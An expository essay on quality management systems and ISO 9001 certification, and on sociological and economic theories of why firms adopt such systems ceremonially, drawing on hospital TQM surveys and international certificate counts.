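# Ceremonial adoption of quality management systems, and how to tell it from real adoption of safety practices at AI developers

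## Quality management systems and how firms become certified

A quality management system is the set of responsibilities, procedures, checks and records that an organization uses to try to meet its customers' requirements consistently. Three approaches to building one have spread widely since the 1980s. Total quality management (TQM) is a company-wide programme of continuous improvement that uses customer data, statistical tools and staff teams. Six Sigma is a project-based method for cutting defects through statistical analysis, run by specially trained staff. ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 family, is a written standard against which outside bodies certify firms. The approaches overlap, and a firm can use all three at once. They differ in what they require staff to do day to day and in whether outsiders check the firm.

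### What each approach requires of a firm

TQM is the loosest of them. No single text defines it, and no outside body decides whether a firm has it. Managers commit to continually improving every process, and teams of staff study their own work with simple tools such as the Pareto chart, a bar chart of causes with the tallest bar first and a line showing their cumulative share. Suppose the nurses on a hospital ward want fewer late doses of medicine. For four weeks they record the reason whenever a dose is more than half an hour late, and they collect 200 cases. In 92 the drug was missing from the ward's cupboard, in 54 somebody had called the nurse away, in 24 the prescription was unclear, and the other 30 had assorted causes. The two tallest bars account for 73% of the cases. The team leaves the unclear prescriptions alone for now, arranges for the pharmacy to restock before the morning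 round, and counts again the next month. The chart is easy to make, but TQM also requires every department to keep counting, changing something and counting again indefinitely, which is harder.

Six Sigma, which Motorola developed in the 1980s, puts the same kind of analysis in the hands of specialists, the senior ones with the title of "black belt". They run projects of a few months, each with a named defect and a target, through five phases: define, measure, analyse, improve, control. The usual unit is defects per million opportunities:

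defects ÷ (units × opportunities for a defect in each unit) × 1,000,000

For example, a billing office might send out 5,000 invoices a month, each with four fields that a clerk can get wrong. If 260 fields are wrong, the error rate is 260 ÷ 20,000, or 13,000 per million. The project team finds that most of the errors come from one screen on which clerks retype the customer's address. The team has the software fill in the address instead, and the count falls to 40 errors, or 2,000 per million. The name Six Sigma refers to a far stricter target, 3.4 per million. That is the share of a normal distribution more than 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and practitioners by convention add another 1.5 to allow for drift in the process, which makes six. In the control phase, the team hands the monthly count to a named person, who has to act if the old error rate comes back.

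ISO 9001 is a list of requirements, first published in 1987 by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. They apply to any organization, whatever its type or size and whatever it supplies, according to the scope statement in ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026). A firm has to set quality objectives, assign responsibilities, control its suppliers and its production, check the results, correct what goes wrong, and keep documents and records of all this. Aldermoor Valves, an invented firm with 120 staff, makes brass valves for heating systems. It tests each valve under pressure, so it needs gauges that read correctly. Its document for this is a written procedure that gives every gauge a number and requires a technician to compare each one with a reference gauge every six months. She enters the date, the reading and her initials, and these entries are the records. If a gauge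 is out by more than 1%, the firm has to remove it from the test bench and recheck the valves that passed on it since its last good check.

### From the written system to the certificate

ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone (ISO, 2017). Certification bodies, most of them private companies, issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies, and an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), runs the arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work.

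Aldermoor begins by writing down its quality management system. It decides which sites and products the system covers, states a quality policy and objectives, names who is responsible for what, and writes procedures for the work that needs them. It may hire a consultant or start from a bought template. How closely the documents match what happens on the shop floor depends on how much effort the firm puts into aligning the two.

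Next, the firm runs the system for some months to build up records, and audits itself. The standard requires internal audits, in which employees check whether colleagues, ideally in other departments, follow the procedures and meet the standard. It also requires a management review, in which the directors go through complaints, results and audit findings and decide what to change.

Aldermoor then chooses and pays a certification body, so the auditor's customer is the firm it audits. Kline writes in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that organizations that want a certificate hire the outside auditors. Certification bodies compete for this business and quote a number of auditor-days based largely on the firm's headcount.

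The certification audit has two stages. In stage one, an auditor reads the documents and judges whether the firm is ready for stage two. In stage two, usually some weeks later, auditors visit the site, trace a few orders through the plant, talk to staff and pull records. They work by sampling, so at Aldermoor an auditor might pick five gauges out of sixty, ask for their calibration records, and ask the technician what she does when a gauge reads high.

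When a firm doesn't meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. A minor nonconformity is a lapse that leaves the system working, such as a single gauge two weeks overdue for calibration. A major one casts doubt on whether the system can do its job, such as a year without any calibration or no internal audit. The firm has to find the cause of either kind and propose a correction. The certification body can accept a plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but it has to verify the correction of a major one before it grants the certificate.

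Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify the firm. The certificate lasts three years and names the sites and activities it covers. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit of part of the system, and they audit the whole system again for renewal before the certificate expires. A firm that leaves serious nonconformities open can lose its certificate sooner.

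### A certified system is not a certified product

The auditor checks whether Aldermoor tests its valves with reliable gauges, keeps the results and acts on failures, but no one in this sequence tests a valve on the customer's behalf. Aldermoor, its customers and the law determine how much pressure a valve must withstand. A maker of umbrellas that last one season can likewise be certified if it promises one season and reliably delivers it.

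ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, the association that preceded Global ACI) say this explicitly about ISO 22000, a related standard on food safety. Their joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, warns that the certificate does not certify products, does not mean that a firm will never have to recall any, and does not mean that an auditor has verified full compliance with the law. Buyers nonetheless treat certificates as evidence about products. A parallel statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, notes that public and private organizations often use ISO 9001 certification to raise confidence in what a supplier provides. The inference is reasonable, since a firm that checks its gauges will probably ship fewer leaking valves, but it holds only if the firm keeps checking them between audits.

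### How many certificates there are

ISO's survey counted over one million ISO 9001 certificates in 2009. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the latest count, reports 1,611,729 valid certificates covering 2,419,972 sites on 31 December 2025. That is about half of all the certificates in the survey, which covers a range of management system standards. The survey includes ISO/IEC 42001, the artificial intelligence standard, for the first time.

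The totals for the years in between are not directly comparable. Kline reports that the Chinese certification body supplied no figures for 2023, and the world total fell by more than 400,000 to 827,048. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification body's summary of the data, gives totals of 837,978 for 2023 and 1,474,118 for 2024, an apparent increase of 76%. China accounts for 651,851 of the 2024 certificates. The other 822,267 are slightly fewer than the 2023 total, so the increase is almost entirely due to China's return to the count. The rise of about 9% from 2024 to 2025 is probably a better guide to the current trend, though the survey's coverage is still changing.

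These are also counts of certificates, not firms. One certificate can cover several sites, one company can hold several certificates, and the survey leaves out certificates from certification bodies without recognised accreditation. A larger limitation is that the survey counts every valid certificate whether or not the firm uses the system behind it, so the totals don't measure how many firms do. TQM and Six Sigma have no comparable register, because a firm only has to announce that it has adopted them.

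### The 2026 revision

ISO published a new edition, ISO 9001:2026, on 16 September 2026, replacing the 2015 edition. *Neue ISO 9001 macht Qualität noch deutlicher zur Führungsaufgabe* (2026), the announcement by the German standards institute DIN, describes a moderate revision that keeps the scope and basic structure, does not require certified firms to rebuild their systems, and separates risks from opportunities more clearly. *ISO 9001:2026 veröffentlicht* (2026) is a notice from DQS, the certification body that issued Germany's first ISO 9001 certificate in 1986, based on a draft of the standard. It reports the change most relevant to telling ceremonial from real adoption, which is that top managers now have an explicit duty to promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour.

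Tobias Lurk, who is responsible for ISO 9001 at the certification company TÜV SÜD (2026), expects the clauses on quality culture to depend less on additional documents than on credible and lasting practice. This is a statement of intent from a company that sells the audits, and it will take some years of audits to show whether auditors can tell a real quality culture from a well-rehearsed one.

Global ACI (2026) gives accreditation bodies until 31 March 2027 to prepare for the new edition, and from 31 March 2028 firms can obtain a first accredited certificate only under that edition. Firms certified under the 2015 edition have until 30 September 2029 to switch, according to ESG Innova (2026), a vendor of management system software. Research on how certified firms behave is therefore still based on the older editions.

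### Ceremonial, failed and partial adoption

Ceremonial adoption means taking up a system in name, documents or structure while daily work goes on largely as before. In substantive adoption, the system changes decisions and daily work. Aldermoor could receive the same certificate either way.

Suppose a valve maker's largest customer, a boiler maker, announces that it will buy only from certified suppliers. If the firm adopts the system ceremonially, the quality manager writes the procedures alone over a winter. When a leaking valve comes back, the foreman replaces it and tells the machinist to watch the thread. Two weeks before the auditors visit, the quality manager fills in all the complaint forms from a year of emails and has every gauge calibrated in one afternoon. If the firm adopts the system substantively, whoever takes a complaint fills in the form that day. By autumn, 26 of the 40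 forms are about castings from one supplier, and the production director stops buying from it even though it is the cheapest.

The forms have the same boxes in both versions, and the ceremonial ones may even be accurate, but they come too late to affect anything. In both versions, Aldermoor wanted the certificate to satisfy the boiler maker. Why a firm adopts a system is a separate question from whether it uses it, and a firm that started under pressure from a customer may still find the records useful.

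A sincere quality program that fails can be mistaken for a ceremonial one. *TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of Kodak, the American maker of photographic film. In 1983 and 1984 Kodak started a company-wide quality campaign. It published a policy statement, held worldwide quality conferences every year, trained employees in statistical techniques, and required managers to draw up their own quality projects. Its operations and competitive position improved considerably, but its financial results disappointed, and pressure grew for drastic restructuring. Top managers were then trying to combine gradual improvement from within with radical cuts from above. A restructuring in 1991 cost $1.6 billion and produced little lasting saving. A new chief financial officer, appointed in January 1993 to tighten financial controls, left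 after eleven weeks of conflict with the chief executive, and the chief executive was gone by August.

Kodak seems to have adopted the quality programme sincerely, though it ran into difficulties. The training and obligatory projects took up a great deal of working time, and the operational gains would be hard to explain if the work had gone on as before. The policy statement and the conferences are weak evidence by themselves, because a firm can stage both. We cannot tell from this case whether the programme contributed to the poor financial results or only failed to prevent them, because we cannot observe how Kodak would have done without it.

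MIT Sloan Management Review describes a less dramatic pattern at other companies, which it presents as more typical. Their programmes brought some tangible improvement, then lost momentum as senior managers turned to other priorities and employees came to doubt that the company was serious. Such a programme can become ceremonial without anyone choosing that outcome, if the annual conference continues after the teams have stopped meeting. The label "ceremonial" therefore applies to a firm at a particular date.

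Partial adoption is the remaining case, and probably a common one, because ISO 9001 has many requirements and few firms will find them all equally useful. Aldermoor might calibrate its gauges and log its complaints faithfully all year, yet treat the internal audit as a form to fill in. Or it might run the system in the machine shop and ignore it in the design office. It would be wrong to call the whole firm ceremonial just because its internal audit is. Researchers who ask only whether a firm "has" ISO 9001 or TQM put faithful, partial and ceremonial adopters in one category. Figures on profits or defects can also mislead, because we would expect disappointing results from a ceremonial Aldermoor, but Kodak adopted sincerely and got them too.

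## Theories of why firms adopt systems they do not use

A firm that adopts a quality management system ceremonially pays for a certificate and then works as before. Sociologists, management researchers and economists have offered explanations that differ on which firms will do this, how long it will last, and what a buyer can still learn from the certificate.

### Formal structure as myth and ceremony

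Before the late 1970s, most theories of bureaucracy held that organizations have departments, job titles and written procedures to coordinate complicated work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) pointed out that researchers who watched organizations at work kept finding people breaking rules, leaving decisions unimplemented and getting round inspections. If the written structure often fails to control the work, its usefulness for control cannot fully explain why so many organizations have one.

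Meyer and Rowan argue that firms adopt such systems for legitimacy, the standing a firm has with outsiders who see it doing what is proper for a firm of its kind. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these definitions myths because people take them for granted as the rational way to reach some goal, whatever their effect on the work. The term doesn't imply that the definitions are false. An organization with the expected parts gets loans, customers and staff more easily, and one without them can be accused of negligence. A firm must post no-smoking signs to avoid that accusation, for instance, whether or not anybody enforces them. Economic forecasts can also help a firm even if nobody there reads or believes them. They reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the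 managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

These expected structures often conflict with efficient work. Some cost money and bring only esteem. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, gains reputation but gets less teaching for each dollar. General rules also fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources can contradict one another. Suppose Aldermoor took its procedures from a template that requires a signed design review for every change to a drawing. On Tuesday a regular customer orders forty valves with a longer thread for Friday, but a design review takes ten days. The machinist skips the review and cuts the valves from a pencilled sketch, as he has done for years, and they fit.

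Meyer and Rowan think that any open response to the mismatch would hurt Aldermoor. A firm that refuses the expected structure loses the support that comes with it. If it shuts itself off and follows the rules rigidly, it can no longer deal with its customers and suppliers. If it admits that the rules don't suit the work, it loses the legitimacy it adopted them to gain. If it promises to reform, it concedes that its present structure is no good.

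The stable solution is decoupling, the separation of formal policy from actual practice. At Aldermoor, for example, staff keep the design review in the binder and throw away the pencilled sketch. Managers hand the work to professionals and don't look at it closely. They state goals vaguely or in terms of activity, as when a hospital promises to treat patients but not to cure them. They avoid collecting data on results. Staff settle practical problems among themselves, and the organization values people who can break the rules to get things done.

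Decoupling lasts only as long as people act as if the written structure works. Meyer and Rowan call this the logic of confidence and good faith. Colleagues avoid looking, keep quiet about what they happen to see, and overlook anomalies. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. Committed staff put effort into making things work behind the scenes, partly to spare the organization embarrassment, and assuming good faith may be the best way to get that effort from them.

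Inspection can expose the gap between an organization's formal system and its actual work, so organizations with such a gap keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ritual. Outsiders often go along with this. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments accept credentials at face value because doing so gives them a more stable relationship with the organization than constant checking would. If Meyer and Rowan are right, firms and auditors will both be tempted to turn the certification audit built into ISO 9001 into a ritual too.

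The theory does not apply equally to all organizations. Meyer and Rowan place organizations on a continuum according to how easily outsiders can evaluate what they produce. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school has educated a graduate badly. Aldermoor is near the car makers on this continuum because a boiler maker can test a valve on a bench, so we should expect less decoupling there than in a school or a hospital. Within Aldermoor, we should expect more decoupling in the design review than in the pressure test.

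The 1977 paper supports its argument with illustrations. It proposes tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans, but reports none. It also takes no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall, so citing it as evidence that ceremonial systems are useless overstates its claims.

### Pressure to become alike

Meyer and Rowan explain how an organization operates with a structure that doesn't fit. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The iron cage revisited*, ask why organizations in the same field end up with the same structures. They call this tendency isomorphism and find it paradoxical, because managers who each try rationally to change their own organization make all of them more similar, without necessarily making them more efficient. DiMaggio and Powell name three sources of the pressure toward isomorphism.

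Coercive pressure comes from organizations a firm depends on and from the expectations of the surrounding society. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) collects many examples involving ISO 9000. The European Community built the standards into its plan for checking products and quality systems ahead of the single market of 1992, and its directives made certification necessary for many firms that wanted to sell there. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Defense, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration decided to accept ISO certification for their suppliers. Aldermoor's boiler maker exerts the same pressure on a smaller scale.

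Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers can't tell what makes a firm succeed, they copy the practices of firms that seem to be succeeding, including practices that may have had nothing to do with the firms' success. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Quality managers who took the same courses and meet at the same conferences tend to recommend the same system to their employers.

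From these mechanisms, DiMaggio and Powell hypothesize that organizations will be more alike where they depend on the same few funders or customers, where goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood, and where managers have the same professional training. Their paper, like Meyer and Rowan's, proposes hypotheses without testing them.

Guler and colleagues tested part of this theory using certificate counts from 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They found that governments and foreign multinationals were the main sources of coercive pressure. Certification also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other, and between countries with similar positions in world trade, whose firms compete with and learn from one another. This is good evidence that pressure and imitation help certificates spread, but it does not show that firms used the systems behind them.

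Isomorphism is easily confused with ceremony, but pressure to conform can also change what a firm does. A customer who insists on a certificate, for example, can also visit the plant and insist on the practice. The two founding papers differ on this point. Meyer and Rowan expect the organizations in an industry to look alike on paper but vary a good deal in what they do, whereas DiMaggio and Powell expect them to converge in structure, culture and output. According to Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, many researchers came to treat isomorphism as a cause of the spread of practices, although the original theory treated it as a result. The fact that most valve makers have a certificate therefore doesn't show, by itself, why any of them got one.

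### Early and late adopters

The two-stage model also predicts that early adopters seek efficiency and later adopters seek legitimacy. It comes from a 1983 study of American cities by the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker. Between 1880 and 1935, many cities adopted civil service procedures, under which they hired staff on merit, usually by examination, instead of rewarding political supporters. The reform spread quickly among cities whose state government ordered it and gradually among those free to choose. Tolbert and Zucker asked which of the cities with a choice adopted it first.

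Tolbert and Zucker (1983) found that a US city's characteristics predicted early adoption of civil service reform but not late adoption. They inferred that the early cities had problems, such as conflict over patronage, that the reform could help solve. By about 1915, people expected a properly run city to have the reform, and cities adopted it whether or not they had those problems. Researchers later tested the same model on hospitals that adopted total quality management (TQM).

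The study has two weaknesses as evidence about ceremonial adoption. Tolbert and Zucker did not observe motives, but inferred legitimacy-seeking from the absence of a correlation, which could have other causes. They also did not observe whether late-adopting cities ran their examinations honestly. The two-stage model is a theory of ceremonial adoption only if one also assumes that a city or firm seeking legitimacy has little reason to change its work once it has the formal structure.

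*Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, a later study of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, found that state and city characteristics largely determined when and where merit systems arrived. The city characteristics included size, the share of foreign-born residents, and the rules for local elections. This fits poorly with the idea that local conditions stopped mattering after 1915, but it doesn't refute it, because an estimate for the whole period could reflect strong effects among early adopters and weak ones among late adopters.

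### Management fashion

Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar who developed his theory in papers from 1991 and 1996, expects firms to drop many structures that have become legitimate, whereas the theories described so far imply that firms tend to keep them. A management fashion is a technique that spreads because managers briefly believe it to be the progressive way to manage. Consultants, business schools, management writers and the business press supply these techniques and compete to be first with the next one. Managers want to appear both rational and up to date, and a technique that every competitor already has no longer makes them look up to date.

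This predicts that firms will adopt a technique rapidly and then abandon it, for reasons that may have little to do with whether it worked. The usual example is quality circles, groups of roughly six to twelve employees who meet regularly to solve problems in their own area of work. American companies adopted them enthusiastically around 1980, and many had dropped them by the end of the decade.

Managers who follow a fashion can be sincere. A manager who believes that quality circles are the future may devote a lot of staff time to them for two years, which makes the adoption substantive while it lasts. The theory explains short-lived adoption better than it explains an empty system that a firm maintains for decades. TQM is a more plausible example of a passing fashion than ISO 9001, because the number of ISO 9001 certificates still seems to be growing. But a firm can drop the name TQM and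 keep using the charts, so a decline in talk about TQM may overstate the decline in its use.

### Certificates as signals

Economists start from the buyer's problem. The boiler maker can't easily tell a careful valve maker from a careless one before signing a contract. In 1973 Michael Spence showed, with education as his main example, that a costly credential can solve this kind of problem even if earning it doesn't improve anyone. The credential only has to cost more for those who lack the quality the buyer wants.

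Call a careful valve maker a good firm and a careless one a pretender. The certificate separates them if

cost to the good firm < benefit of the certificate < cost to the pretender.

Suppose the certificate brings in extra orders worth 100. Certification costs the good firm 60, because it already tests its gauges and can find its complaint records. It would cost the pretender 140, because the pretender has to reconstruct a year of records, stop production to put the plant in order, and probably pay for a second audit visit. The good firm gains 40 by certifying and the pretender would lose 40, so only the good firm certifies. The boiler maker can then rely on the certificate without seeing the plant.

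If the audits become lenient, so that the auditor accepts records written the week before and doesn't ask to see the machine shop, the pretender's cost falls to 80. The pretender now gains 20 by certifying, so both kinds of firm certify, and the certificate no longer distinguishes them.

The benefit of certification falls below 100 once buyers realize that some certified firms are pretenders. Suppose there are 100 good firms and 100 pretenders, a good supplier is worth 100 more to a buyer than a pretender, and buyers learn roughly what share of certified firms are good. They will then pay 100 times that share for a certificate. If every firm certified, the share would be one half and the benefit 50, less than the pretender's cost of 80. So pretenders certify only until the benefit falls to 80, which happens when 25 of them have joined the 100 good firms (100 ÷ 125 = 0.8). This halves the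 good firm's gain from 40 to 20. The certificate still carries some information, since 80% of certified firms are good compared with 50% of all firms. If the pretender's cost fell to 60, the benefit would fall to 60 too, and a good firm would gain nothing by staying certified.

Leniency therefore weakens the signal by degrees, and the strength that remains depends on how much more certification costs a careless firm than a careful one. Published figures on the cost of certification don't show this difference. Guler and colleagues give an average of about $187,000 per firm in 1996, with a range from $50,000 to several million dollars depending on the size and complexity of production. A cost that rises with the size of the plant doesn't separate careful firms from careless ones, even when it is high.

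In this theory, a good firm need not use the system it certifies. If Aldermoor had excellent machinists and its own long-standing habits, it might write procedures that nobody opens again, obtain the certificate cheaply because its plant is already in order, and ship valves that don't leak. Its adoption would be ceremonial, but the boiler maker's inference would still be correct. Evidence that certified firms make better products therefore doesn't show that they use their quality systems.

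### Systems that firms use without result

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that research on decoupling had concentrated on the wrong gap, the one Meyer and Rowan described between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell describe another gap, between practice and purpose, which they call means-ends decoupling. A firm carries out its policy, but nobody has shown that the policy helps to achieve its goal.

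Suppose most of Aldermoor's leaks come from tiny holes in the brass castings that open only after months of heating and cooling. The firm calibrates every gauge on time, logs every complaint the same day and holds a quality meeting each month. But the pressure test on new valves can't detect the holes, and the complaint form doesn't record the valve's age. An auditor who arrived unannounced would find everyone following the procedures, but the valves would leak as often as before.

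Bromley and Powell think this form has become more common as outsiders demand more monitoring and more evidence of compliance. When a firm has to show auditors and customers that it carries out its policies, it becomes harder to ignore them and easier to hire people who carry them out conscientiously, whether or not the policies help. Meyer and Rowan's example of a hospital that treats patients without promising to cure them is close to the same idea. Bromley and Powell add that stricter compliance checks can replace a gap between policy and practice with one between practice and results. The new gap also wastes more of people's time, because they follow a procedure that has no effect instead of ignoring it.

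Means-ends decoupling is harder to establish than ordinary decoupling. An observer can show that Aldermoor ignores its design review by following a few orders through the plant, but to show that its quality meetings achieve nothing, the observer would have to know how many valves would have leaked without them. A lack of evidence that a practice works also doesn't prove that it doesn't work, because a firm may calibrate its gauges for a year before it has the data to show any benefit.

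### Where the accounts disagree

The overall growth of certification does not show which of these explanations is right. The number of ISO 9000 certificates rose from about 27,000 in 1993 to more than 400,000 by the end of 1999, according to Guler and colleagues. New practices often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few potential adopters remain. Customer pressure, imitation, fashion, signalling and the system's effectiveness can each produce the rising part of such a curve.

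The theories are easier to tell apart by what happens after adoption rises. Abrahamson's theory predicts that firms will drop the system when a newer one arrives. Meyer and Rowan's predicts that they will keep it as long as customers and regulators regard it as proper, even if it does nothing for the work. In the signalling account, firms give up the certificate because too many others hold it without following the system, and the good firms should be the first to leave or look for a stricter one.

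The theories also differ on inspection. Meyer and Rowan expect firms to avoid close inspection and outsiders not to press for it. In the signalling account, good firms should want strict audits and pay extra for them, because lenient audits halve their gain in the example above. If careful firms choose the auditor known as the most lenient, that counts against signalling, at least where buyers can tell auditors apart. If audits become stricter, signalling predicts that pretenders will give up their certificates, while Bromley and Powell would expect many of them to start following the procedures without getting better results.

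Lex Donaldson, an organization theorist who has criticised institutional theory at length, objects to using the timing of adoption to test the two-stage model, because late adopters may also want the efficiency gains. They may have waited for other firms to show that the system worked, or for it to become cheaper. Suppose a quality system would save valve makers between 40 and 200 a year, depending on how complicated their products are. In 1990 it costs 150 a year to run, so only firms with complicated products adopt it, and a researcher finds that complexity predicts adoption. By 2000, templates and software have cut the cost to 30. Every remaining firm now gains by adopting, and complexity no longer predicts which of them will. Tolbert and Zucker found the same pattern in their cities, but in this example it arises without any firm seeking legitimacy.

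The objection shows only that the dates of adoption and the characteristics of adopters are compatible with seeking either efficiency or legitimacy, so a researcher also has to look at what late adopters do with the system. If they write up their records just before each audit, and stop altogether when the boiler maker no longer asks for a certificate, Donaldson's explanation becomes hard to maintain. The legitimacy explanation is also hard to maintain if the firms go on using the records to choose their suppliers, even though they adopted late and under pressure.

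## Surveys and records of who adopted, when and why

American hospitals provide the best-known test of the two-stage model on a quality system. Many started TQM programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and in 1993 researchers surveyed hospitals across the country about their programmes. Two teams later analysed the replies. One concluded that early adopters fitted TQM to their own needs, while later ones copied the standard version and gained legitimacy from it. The other found that the reasons chief executives gave for adopting were only very weakly related to when they adopted.

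### Customized and standard programmes

*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 hospitals. Tolbert and Zucker knew only whether and when each city had adopted civil service reform, but Westphal and colleagues also knew which quality practices each hospital had adopted. In their terms, a hospital conformed to the extent that it introduced the same practices as other adopters, and customized to the extent that its practices differed.

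As a simplified example of such a measure, suppose a questionnaire lists ten practices, and most hospitals with TQM have the first six and lack the last four. Consider two invented hospitals, St Anne's and Northfield. St Anne's has exactly those six, so it matches the usual pattern on all ten items. Northfield has three of the common six and two of the uncommon four, so it matches on only five items and counts as having customized its programme.

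Westphal and colleagues expected later adopters to conform more to the standard form of total quality management (TQM), and expected conformity to make a hospital more legitimate but less efficient. Their results supported this. Early adopters customized TQM to become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy from the standard form.

The study also covered hospitals' ties to one another through alliances and multi-hospital systems. Westphal and colleagues predicted that ties to other hospitals with TQM would make early adopters conform less and late adopters conform more. Early on there was no standard version to pass along, so partners could only share what had worked in their own hospitals. Later they could tell a newcomer what a proper programme contained. The evidence was consistent with this prediction too.

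By then, the partners may have worked out which practices were worth having, so copying them could have been efficient. Conforming hospitals were less efficient, which counts against this explanation, but starting TQM could itself lower efficiency for a while. A hospital in its first year of TQM pays for courses and takes staff off the wards to attend them before it has saved anything. If late adopters conform more and are also newer to the programme, conformity will be associated with low efficiency even where the standard practices work well.

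An adopter's conformity also doesn't show whether its adoption was ceremonial. St Anne's may run all six of its practices every week, while Northfield may have left out three because they were expensive. The study is good evidence that the form of TQM became more standard as it spread, but weaker evidence about how much anybody used it.

### The reasons chief executives gave

Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss went back to the 1993 survey in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (2009) and used the motives that the chief executives themselves had stated. The original researchers had sent out 5,492 questionnaires and received 3,303 back, a response rate of 60%. Of the hospitals that replied, 2,230, or 68%, had adopted TQM. (Westphal and colleagues' sample is larger than this, so it presumably includes some hospitals without a programme.)

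The share among all hospitals is less certain. It could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the 2,189 hospitals that didn't reply had TQM, to 80%, if all of them did. Chief executives whose hospitals had TQM were probably more likely to fill in the questionnaire, so the true share may well be below 68%.

Kennedy and Fiss distinguished economic motives from social ones, and hopes of gain from fears of loss. A hospital's chief executive might adopt quality management for the economic gain of cutting the cost of each admission, or to avoid the social loss of seeming backward to doctors and accreditors. Kennedy and Fiss found that economic gain mattered no more to early adopters than to late ones, although the two-stage model implies that it should matter most to the early ones.

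The date of adoption explained at most about 4% of the variance in any of the motives, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. If dates and motives both follow a bell curve, someone who guessed from adoption dates alone which of two randomly chosen hospitals had the stronger motive would be right about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Hospitals that said they sought gains generally implemented more of TQM than hospitals that said they wanted to avoid losses, although one coefficient ran the other way. That inconsistency makes any interpretation tentative, but the distinction between hope and fear may be more useful than the one between efficiency and legitimacy. A hospital that hopes to become known for quality has a reason to build a programme that would hold up if someone visited, while one that only fears being the last in town without TQM can stop once it has something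 to show.

The two analyses can be reconciled. By 1992 a hospital could buy the same standard programme from a consultant whether it wanted lower costs or approval. Both kinds of hospital would look like conformists in Westphal and colleagues' data, though their chief executives could truthfully give different reasons for adopting. So the form of TQM could change a good deal over the years while the mix of motives hardly changed. A hospital's late adoption of the standard version therefore doesn't show that it wanted only legitimacy.

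The reasons organizations give for adopting are also evidence for the two-stage model. *The Sequence of Isomorphism* (2021), which compares a survey of quality management in higher education with one in the health sector, reports that early adopters were more likely to have instrumental reasons and late adopters institutional ones. The difference could be small, since a correlation of 0.2 would be enough to produce this result in a large sample. But it is in the direction Tolbert and Zucker predicted, and in two sectors, so Kennedy and Fiss's result shouldn't be read as showing that motives never shift as a practice spreads. I think it's safer to conclude that any such shift is too weak to classify a particular organization by when it adopted.

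### Training at the top and on the wards

In the 1993 survey, the average training rates are better evidence of how deeply hospitals adopted TQM than the motives are. In the average hospital with TQM, 88% of senior managers had received training in it, against 27% of staff. At those rates, a hospital with 25 senior managers and 1,000 other staff would have trained 22 of the managers and 270 of the staff. The 730 untrained staff would include most of the nurses who give out medicines and most of the billing clerks.

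This is a shallow spread for a method that relies on staff teams. A ceremonial programme would look like this, since managers are the people who meet accreditors and speak at conferences. But a sincere programme would also look like this at an early stage, because hospitals usually train managers first and training takes time to reach other staff. A hospital that trains 9% of its staff each year reaches 27% after three years.

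The 27% average also doesn't show how training was distributed across hospitals. Every hospital might have trained about a quarter of its staff, or a quarter of the hospitals might have trained nearly everyone while the rest trained hardly anyone below the managers. The second pattern would mean that a minority of hospitals adopted quality management in substance and the majority adopted it superficially. Training is also only a precondition for substantive adoption, since a nurse can attend a two-day course on Pareto charts and never draw one.

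### Why the date of adoption misleads

Late adopters had had less time by 1993, which alone can make their adoption look ceremonial. If two hospitals each train 9% of their staff a year, one that started in 1988 will have trained 45% by the time of the survey, and one that started in 1992 will have trained 9%. A researcher who compares them will find five times as much adoption at the first hospital, even though the two are equally committed.

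How customized a programme looks can also depend on how long the hospital has had it. A hospital might begin with the consultant's template and change it as staff find parts that don't suit them, so that its programme looks standard after one year and customized after five.

The usual remedy is to control statistically for experience, but in a single survey this is impossible, because

years of experience = 1993 − year of adoption.

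A single survey can't separate the effect of when a firm adopted from the effect of its years of experience, because the adoption date determines the years of experience. It would help to compare firms the same number of years after adoption, e.g. the 1988 adopters in 1989 with the 1992 adopters in 1993, which requires at least two rounds of questions.

Dropouts bias the comparison in the same direction. Some hospitals that started TQM in 1988 will have given it up before 1993, and if they then answered that they had no programme, the survey didn't count them as early adopters. That leaves the early adopters for whom TQM lasted, while the 1992 adopters still include hospitals that would soon lose interest. Early adopters will therefore look more serious in such a survey than the whole group did when it started.

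These problems add to Donaldson's objection that late adopters may have waited for the system to become cheaper or better proven. A gap between early and late adopters in a single survey is therefore poor evidence for the two-stage model, although none of these problems shows that the model is false. When an organization adopted a system is also a poor guide to whether it uses that system.

### Certificates in 85 countries

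Official counts of ISO 9000 certificates don't depend on what executives remember. Guler and colleagues used them to work out which pressures made certification spread, and the counts show how unevenly it did.

| Country | September 1993 | December 1998 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 | 2 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 | 16 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 | 12 |
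| Japan | 434 | 8,613 | 20 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 | 236 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 | 6 |

Britain had a head start because ISO based the standards on a British standard from 1979, and firms already held about 6,000 certificates under that standard in 1987. Britain's share of the world's certificates fell from 60% to 22% in these five years.

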